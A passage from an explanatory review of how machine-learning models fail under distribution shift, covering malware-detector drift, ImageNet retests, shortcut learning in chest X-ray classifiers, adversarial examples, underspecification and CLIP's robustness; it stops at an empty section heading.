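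Torralba and Efros used support vector machines, which are simpler than deep networks, with hand-designed image features, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. They attributed it partly to the data. If a collection shows only the backs of racing cars, no reasonable method will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. Adding data from another collection helped, but in one comparison it took about four car examples from another collection to match one from PASCAL.

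### Why network operators did not use learned detectors

Intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks in network traffic, involves opponents who change their methods, whereas nobody had arranged those photographs to defeat a recogniser. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson reviewed the field in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had spent years on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, and many of these did well in studies. Yet operators relied almost entirely on systems that match traffic against descriptions of known attacks, even though machine learning was already succeeding at spam filtering and product recommendations.

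Their main explanation was that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to those it has seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to find attacks for which it has no examples. The detector can do this only if its training data cover everything normal, so that whatever is left over must be an attack. Real networks constantly break that assumption, because traffic varies so much from hour to hour and from site to site that new but harmless activity is common and a stable picture of "normal" is hard to obtain.

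Mistakes by security detectors also do more harm than bad book recommendations. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is low, as in the malware example in the first section. Alarms are also hard to act on, because an anomaly detector only flags traffic as unusual, and the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. That may depend on local policy. For example, file sharing may be routine at a university but forbidden at a bank.

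Sommer and Paxson thought the good scores were weak evidence, because many studies still used simulated attack data from 1998 and 1999. Organisations rarely share real traffic, which contains private information. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose narrower tasks and to find out why a detector works, instead of reporting only that it does.

This argument drew on experience rather than a new experiment. Android malware researchers could run experiments more easily because a public archive, AndroZoo, holds millions of dated apps, along with the number of antivirus engines that flagged each one.

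### Putting malware in order of time

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) drew 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from this archive, about 10% of which were malware. They rebuilt or reran three published detectors. DREBIN checks an app for a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests, and adds up a weight for each one it finds. MaMaDroid analyses which functions call which others. The third is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features.

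Studies in this field usually report the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of alarms that are right and recall is the share of malware that the detector catches. The usual procedure was to shuffle all the apps and split them at random. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with other ways of dividing the same apps.

| Division of the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
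|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches the conditions a company faces. In a random split, nearly every malware family has members in the training set, and a detector often needs only one member to recognise the rest. A detector in use has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained. In the third row, if the malware is older than the harmless apps, the detector can take a shortcut by treating any app that calls a recently added Android function as new, and therefore harmless.

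A larger share of malware in the test also raises a detector's F1, because its alarms are right more often when malware is common, as the label-shift example showed. MaMaDroid's original study reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN on mostly malicious apps, its F1 was 0.45 in a test with 10% malware and 0.94 in one with 90%.

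The neural network held up best over the two test years, with an average monthly F1 of 0.64, but it caught only about half of the malware. DREBIN did better in the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the network's learned features became outdated more slowly than hand-picked ones, and warned against assuming this would hold elsewhere.

When experts labelled the 1% of new apps about which DREBIN was least certain, about 30 a month, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 10% raised it to 0.80, and labelling everything raised it only to 0.82. The researchers also tried setting uncertain apps aside for a person to inspect. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72 but put 10,283 apps in quarantine. With MaMaDroid, they set aside 3,595 apps and the score fell from 0.32 to 0.28, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes.

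### Malware detection in 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover much longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) assembled over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. A small neural network missed 2.5% of the malware from those two years, 52% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the malware from 2018 onwards. Its false-alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 4.0% and then fell to 1.1%, so an operator who watched only the alarms would have had little reason to suspect that the detector was missing most malware.

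*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, trained detectors only on apps from 2013. Detectors that inspect an app without running it had F1 scores of about 0.90 on apps from 2014, about 0.4 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and between 0.28 and 0.36 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Adding information from running the app and from its internal structure raised one detector's score on the latest period from 0.36 to 0.48.

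The results with regular updates matter more, because a company is unlikely to leave a detector unchanged for ten years. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better of two updating methods scored 0.96 on 2014, 0.87 on 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on the years since. The other method's score fell to 0.21. Updating recovers much of the loss, but even the better method does clearly worse on recent apps than on early ones. These data also contain a larger share of malware than a typical app store, which tends to raise the scores.

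Malware detectors go out of date partly because harmless apps change, and this would happen even if malware authors did nothing. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had drifted further than malicious ones, especially in their internal structure.

The main limit on updating malware detectors is the supply of labelled apps. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand. Labelling even 1% of those 10,000 apps would exceed the company's capacity. *CITADEL* (2025), which tries to learn from unlabelled apps as well, criticises earlier updating methods for assuming a continuous supply of labels, and notes that malware often changes abruptly.

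One way to reduce retraining is to do it only when the data have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, marked out the region where most samples lie and retrained when the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside it changed enough. Far fewer models needed retraining than with retraining at every interval, and accuracy was only slightly lower. The method uses only the inputs because, as the researchers note, a malware detector's current accuracy is usually not reliably known. Like the distance d, it therefore cannot react to new malware whose features resemble those of earlier samples.

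Ordering the apps by time has not made the scores trustworthy either. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two datasets that cover the same years and obey all of TESSERACT's rules, and every detector scored higher on one of them. The choice of years also made a large difference. On one dataset, the detector MalScan scored 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. A study that used only the second pair of years would have made MalScan look reliable.

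The source of the apps mattered even more. DREBIN scored 0.78 when trained and tested on Google Play apps, and 0.27 when trained on Google Play and tested on apps from other stores. In another experiment, Chow and colleagues took the harmless apps from one source and the malware from the other. DREBIN's score rose to 0.90, but fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test. It had largely learned to recognise the store, as the classifiers in the first section learned to recognise the background behind a bird.

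The labels introduce a further bias. TESSERACT, LAMDA and McNdroid all count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none does, and they discard apps flagged by one to three engines. Chow and colleagues calculate that this threshold removes more than half of the apps in the archive that at least one engine flagged. Malware that every engine misses is labelled harmless, so detecting it counts as a false alarm.

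## 2012–2020: how deep networks fared on shifted tests, and why

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, won the main annual contest in image recognition by a wide margin. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 categories. Over the next six years, AlexNet's successors raised the best accuracy on ImageNet's test images from 57% to 83%, and by some measures they overtook people. A series of tests between 2013 and 2020 showed that many researchers had been too quick to conclude that networks trained on so many varied pictures would also work reliably on new ones.

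### A second ImageNet test

Researchers had been comparing their networks on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the networks might have become adapted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedure to build a second test set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions for selecting those that showed each object.

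Every network did worse on the 10,000 new images. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet's fell from 57% to 44%. Sampling error could account for about one point of each drop.

If years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old images, the newest networks should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

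For each point that networks gained on the old test, they gained 1.1 points on the new one, and their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They built three versions of the new test, each requiring a different share of workers to agree that an image showed the object.

| How they chose the new images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
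|---|---|---|
| To match the original test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

Although the labels were correct in all three versions, accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the worst and best networks designed after AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured share was noisy. If the new pool contained more unclear images than the original, an image with a measured share of 80% was often a less clear one whose share was too high by chance. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The retest is therefore weak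 evidence that networks fail on new images of the same difficulty, and much better evidence that their accuracy depends on details of image selection. People may be less sensitive to such details. When Recht and colleagues ran a similar retest on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, human accuracy did not drop significantly on the new images that were hardest for the networks.

### Corrupted images and unusual poses

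Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested networks that had trained only on clean images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test images, including noise, motion blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity.

Their main score adds up a network's error rates over the five levels and divides by AlexNet's total, so AlexNet scores 100% on every corruption. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, averaged 76.7%, but it also made fewer mistakes on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. A second score subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of better designs had made networks more accurate in general, but snow or blur still reduced their accuracy by about as much as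 before.

Some later designs did better, including ResNeXt-101, a larger network with a relative score of 80.1%. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary pictures and pictures redrawn in the style of paintings improved its main score from 76.7% to 69.3%. However, earlier studies reviewed by Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

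Much smaller changes to an image could also change a network's answer. When an image gradually changed size over a sequence of frames, ResNet-18 gave different answers for consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects at home. Each worker got instructions from a phone app on which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. This broke the usual links between an object and its surroundings, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The dataset contains 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

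On those 113 classes, six leading networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on the matching ImageNet images. ResNet-152 was right on its first guess only 29% of the time. Seven people asked to name the objects in a scene were right about 95% of the time. Between the best and worst conditions, the networks' accuracy differed by about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. According to Barbu and colleagues, choosing only the favourable conditions restored most of the lost accuracy.

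*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argued that the networks had learned to label single objects, while many of the new photographs showed several. A network may correctly answer "table" and be marked wrong because the test expected another object in the picture. For *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), researchers drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 images from the shared categories so that each object could be tested separately. Cropping the images to these boxes recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the networks still did far worse than on ImageNet. The presence of other objects also can't explain why turning an object affects accuracy so much.

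Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet images raised its score only slowly, to 39% with 8 images per shared category and 50% with 64.

### Pneumonia detectors in other hospitals

In one medical study, the cause of the failure could be isolated. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They measured the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

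A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A network trained on images from both had the highest AUC, 0.931, on new images from the two hospitals combined. But its AUC was 0.815 at Indiana, and when the two training hospitals were tested separately, it was only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

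The network could score higher on the combined set than on either part because far more X-rays were labeled with pneumonia at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%). Most X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and most without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861.

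Zech and colleagues showed that a network can follow such a rule. One network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It could do so from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image, but also from most other parts of the image.

They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia was.

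| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital an X-ray came from predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on the usual test and the worse it scored on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

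Training a separate network for each hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. Performance can also fall over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second, partly later set of X-rays from the same institution.

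### Perturbations that an attacker computes

Nobody had arranged the snow or the hospital markers to fool a network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied what happens when someone does. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l,

where f is the network's answer. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. These *adversarial examples* are the worst-case version of a shifted test.

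Random noise was far less harmful than changes computed to fool the network. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51% right. Some adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or entirely different training images. An attacker without access to a network can therefore sometimes prepare an attack using a substitute.

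Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an input can fool networks because networks respond to them in a nearly linear way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker shifts each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.9, which is enough to overturn most decisions. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel, and their typical total is √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14. The attacker's shifts therefore have 28 times the effect of random ones. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it rises to 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has three values per pixel. Near-linearity also explains why some attacks work on several networks, since networks that learn the same task tend to end up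 with similar weights.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Beery notes that this takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a search. Recht and colleagues found that a network with adversarial training lost as much accuracy on their new CIFAR-10 test as ordinary networks with the same original score.

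### New combinations of familiar words

Researchers used language to revisit the debate of the 1980s and 1990s about whether networks recombine what they know. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions they stand for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "turn left" means LTURN. They trained recurrent networks, including Elman's design, to translate commands into actions, and tried 180 network variants in each experiment.

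| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself; other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself; other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The random split was easy even with little data. One network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the test commands right. Nearly every part of a test command had appeared in training next to other parts.

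The last two rows differ because the networks had practised using LTURN in sequences, but not JUMP. LTURN appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". One network's internal code for "run" was similar to its codes for "look" and "walk", but its code for "jump" was not similar to any other, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not apply to "jump twice". After seeing "jump" in 8 combinations, the best network got 38% of the rest right. It got 88% after seeing 32, which is more examples than a person would need to understand a new verb.

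The network also had trouble with longer sequences, partly because it stopped too early. When the experimenters forced it to produce the right number of actions, the best result on these sequences rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The objection has some merit, because a network that has only seen "jump" by itself has little evidence that it is a verb like "run". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) found that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than the recurrent ones but made errors that followed no pattern. This suggests that they had not fully learned the rules either.

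Lake and Baroni themselves gave a stronger reply in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a transformer, the design behind current language models, on a long series of small tasks. Each task contained a few commands with their answers and one new command to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the network could not store them in its weights and had to work them out from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

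On an invented language with 14 example instructions, 25 people answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. A version of this training brought errors below 1% on the SCAN tests that involve new words and word combinations, including "jump", but did not solve the test with longer sequences.

This counters the claim that a standard network cannot combine words systematically. It does so by changing the training distribution. The network trained on thousands of tasks in which a word appears once and then has to be combined with others, so combining a new verb with other words was a familiar kind of problem. The training did not include practice with longer answers, and the network still failed on them.

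### Why training favours shortcuts

The hospital markers are a shortcut as defined in the first section. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts cause many failures of deep networks, and that animals and students take them too. They describe an experiment in which rats that seemed to tell colours apart were actually using the smell of the paint.

The first section showed that a network can learn a shortcut instead of the intended feature because the shortcut makes fewer mistakes. This can also happen when the two are equally accurate, if the shortcut is easier to learn. Beery gives the example of a network trained to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, where every 4 has a white pixel added in the corner and every 9 has one added one position further along. The network can tell the digits apart by that pixel alone, and moving it reverses the answer.

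The update rule from the section on the 1990s explains why the network doesn't learn the shapes. Each weight changes in proportion to the network's current error. At the start, the network gives each digit a probability of 50%, so its error is 0.5. The pixel is always in the same place, so its weights grow quickly, while the shape of a 4 varies from writer to writer and takes longer to learn. Once the pixel alone brings the probability of the right answer to 99.3%, the error is 0.007. The weights for shape then change about 70 times more slowly than at the start, so the network nearly stops learning about shape.

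### Equal scores, different failures

In that example, training favours one rule over the other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described cases where the training data favour neither rule, so the rule the network uses depends on chance. They called a problem *underspecified* when the same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

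A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose features u and v are always equal in training, and the right answer is their shared value. The model outputs a × u + b × v, so it fits the training data perfectly whenever a + b = 1. Because u and v are equal, every update changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b stays at its random starting value.

| Start | After training | Output in training (v = u) | Output if v reverses (v = −u) |
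|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = −0.1 | a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | u | 0.4u |
| a = −0.1, b = 0.3 | a = 0.3, b = 0.7 | u | −0.4u |

If u is the feature that matters and only the sign of the output counts, the first model is still always right after the shift and the second is always wrong. No test on data from the original source can distinguish them.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The 50 networks had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied much more on some of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed most on images from a type of camera absent from training.

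This is consistent with the straight line that Recht and colleagues found, in which the old score predicted the new one very well. Their networks ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test, and over a range that wide, differences in general skill matter most. A developer choosing between several networks that all score 76% can't use the line to rank them and has to test them on shifted data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

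Even when a network has learned the right pattern from its examples, it may not continue that pattern beyond them. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks with the most common type of hidden unit, the rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that the output of a wide network with one hidden layer approaches a straight line in any direction away from the training data, and they found the same behaviour in experiments with deeper networks.

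Suppose a network has to learn y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. Four hidden units give a reasonable fit:

f(x) = ½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x) + max(0, x − ½) + max(0, −x − ½).

Each unit is a straight line with one bend, at the point where it switches on, so their sum is made of straight pieces that meet at −½, 0 and ½. Between −1 and 1, the network's error is at most 0.0625. Above ½ there are no more bends, so the output is exactly 1.5x − 0.5.

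Adding units can make the fit inside the range arbitrarily close. If all the units' bends lie inside the range, the last piece approaches the line 2x − 1, which is tangent to the curve at x = 1.

| x | Correct answer, x² | Four hidden units | Perfect fit from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 19 |

A network with a perfect score on held-back examples between −1 and 1 would still have an error of 81 at x = 10. A real network may also have bends outside that range, but the training examples do not fully determine them. A unit that switches on only above 1.5 outputs 0 for every training example, so its weights keep their random starting values, as did the weights from the unused digit in Marcus's copying experiment.

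Units that level off for large inputs fail differently, making the output flat instead of a sloped line. A network that receives x² as an extra input can get every answer right, because the answer is then a linear function of its inputs. Xu and colleagues recommend building the curved part of the problem into the inputs or the network in this way, but as in the 1990s, someone has to know what that part is.

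Straight-line extrapolation also causes false confidence. A classifier usually computes probabilities from the differences between its class scores. If two scores grow as 3t and 2t with the distance t from the data, the first class has a probability of 73% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 10. Confidence therefore rises as inputs become less familiar, which makes it hard to detect unfamiliar inputs by looking for low confidence.

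### Attempts to learn what stays the same

If shortcuts are links that hold in one environment and fail in another, training data from several environments should help expose them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method based on this idea. The network computes features of the input, and a final step turns those features into an answer. The method looks for features for which the same final step is best in every environment, and adds a penalty to the loss when the best final step differs between environments.

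They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

Ordinary training pools the two environments. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled data, so the network relied on it, and its accuracy fell to about 17% in the test. A classifier based on colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single final step suits both, and the new method can detect this mismatch. A classifier based on shape should be 75% confident in both. With the penalty, test accuracy was about 67%.

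The method depends on the misleading feature's link to the label differing between environments. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as shape. Distributionally robust optimisation instead trains the network for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. Beery points out that its guarantee covers only shifts within that distance, and that nobody has a good way to measure the distance between two collections of a million images.

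By 2020 there were many such methods, and most of the papers introducing them reported an improvement over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on Invariant Risk Minimization, checked whether these improvements were real. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a shared set of tests with seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs and sketches, or cameras in different places. They gave every method the same networks and the same number of attempts at finding good settings, then tested it on an environment absent from training.

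Under these conditions, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average. Part of the explanation is how researchers choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty. Earlier papers often did not make clear how they chose them, and a researcher who uses the test environment to choose has information that a real user lacks. On the coloured digits, Invariant Risk Minimization kept a clear advantage when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on the test environment. The advantage almost disappeared when they used held-back data from the training environments, because the settings that make the model rely on colour score best on those data.

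DomainBed's ordinary training was also stronger than the baselines in earlier papers. With a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, it matched or beat the best published results of the specialised methods.

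## 2020–2024: whether larger and more varied training data closes the gap

By 2020, specialised training methods had done little better than ordinary training when networks were tested on images unlike their training data. The main alternative was to change that data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the networks used a technique meant to make them more robust, such as adversarial training. These techniques often helped against artificial changes such as added noise, but most did not help with unmodified photographs from a new source. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped on several kinds of new photographs, but some networks trained on 100 times as many images gained nothing.

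### Accuracy on the line

The second ImageNet test had shown that accuracy on old images predicts accuracy on new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested for the same pattern on other datasets. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, to modern networks. They compared each model's accuracy on held-back data with its accuracy on shifted data. For satellite photographs from later years, a straight line relating the two accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. Making a model bigger, training it for longer or giving it more examples from the same source moved it along the line but not above it.

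The lines are straight only because Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28, and 99% becomes 2.33.

They also gave a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has a z-score of θ·μ/σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves μ a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new z-score is

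z_new = (α/γ) × z_old + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ.

With d features, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d is 100,000. The last term then almost vanishes, and every linear classifier falls on the same line regardless of its weights. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, the line gives these values:

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shifted errors per ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
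| 99.9% | 98.5% | 15 |

The gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data narrows as models improve, which is a good argument for building better models. But the error rate falls proportionally much more slowly on shifted data than on familiar data, so tests on familiar data become a worse guide to how often a very accurate model will fail on shifted data.

The line also depends on the shift being independent of the model. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ = −θ, so θ·Δ = −1. If β/γσ is 2, the classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy then gets 13.5% right after the shift instead of 81.5%.

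Under some shifts that arise by chance, accuracy on the new data does not follow a line with accuracy on familiar data either. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Networks with about 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95% at the new one. When the researchers added random noise to small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. It accounted for 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the photographs do. Their simple model predicts this difference, but they had no general way to tell in advance which shifts would follow a line.

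### Measuring robustness separately from skill

If better models do better everywhere, a rise in shifted accuracy does not show that a technique made a model more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore defined *effective robustness* as

shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β(x) is now the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. They gave an example with two models, to which we can apply the line from the second ImageNet test, 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

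| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

Model B is still the better choice for someone who only wants to classify the shifted photographs, because its accuracy on them is one point higher. A technique can even raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

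The gains from extra data were small in 2020. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above the trend. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images at Google, one was 1.1 points above the trend and the other 0.2 points below.

### CLIP rises above the trend

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reported a much larger gain with CLIP, which they trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes each image's list similar to its own caption's list and different from other captions' lists. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match. Researchers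 can therefore test CLIP on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labelled examples, which they call *zero-shot* use.

Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven collections of photographs and drawings that differ from ImageNet's images by up to 75%. On the second ImageNet test, their accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for most networks trained on ImageNet.

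Radford and colleagues then fitted a new final layer to CLIP using ImageNet's training images. This raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. But average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly, and accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds, fell by 3.8 points. Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. The new layer may have learned cues that work only on ImageNet, though Radford and colleagues said they had no confident explanation.

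### Tracing the gain to the data

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so it was unclear which difference explained its success. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of data, its source, the use of captions in training, the phrases used for classification, and the training objective.

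Earlier work had ruled out the amount of training data as the reason for CLIP's robustness. Training on a random subset of the data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted test sets. To test whether captions were the reason, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one group of networks on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP.

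They also did the reverse, keeping varied images and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then taught it to classify using the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million photographs with their captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so language added almost no robustness. They also tested more than a hundred variations in the classification phrases and applied similar training objectives to ImageNet images, but neither explained CLIP's advantage.

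Fang and colleagues concluded that the more varied training distribution was the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers use millions of varied images without paying people to label them. The experiments are strong evidence that the source of the images matters, but weaker evidence that variety is the reason, because the collections also differed in other ways, including how closely their images resembled the test images.

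The benefits of CLIP's training data also had limits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than comparable ImageNet networks to natural shifts, but generally not to the other kinds of shift the study tested.

### Were the tests still unfamiliar?

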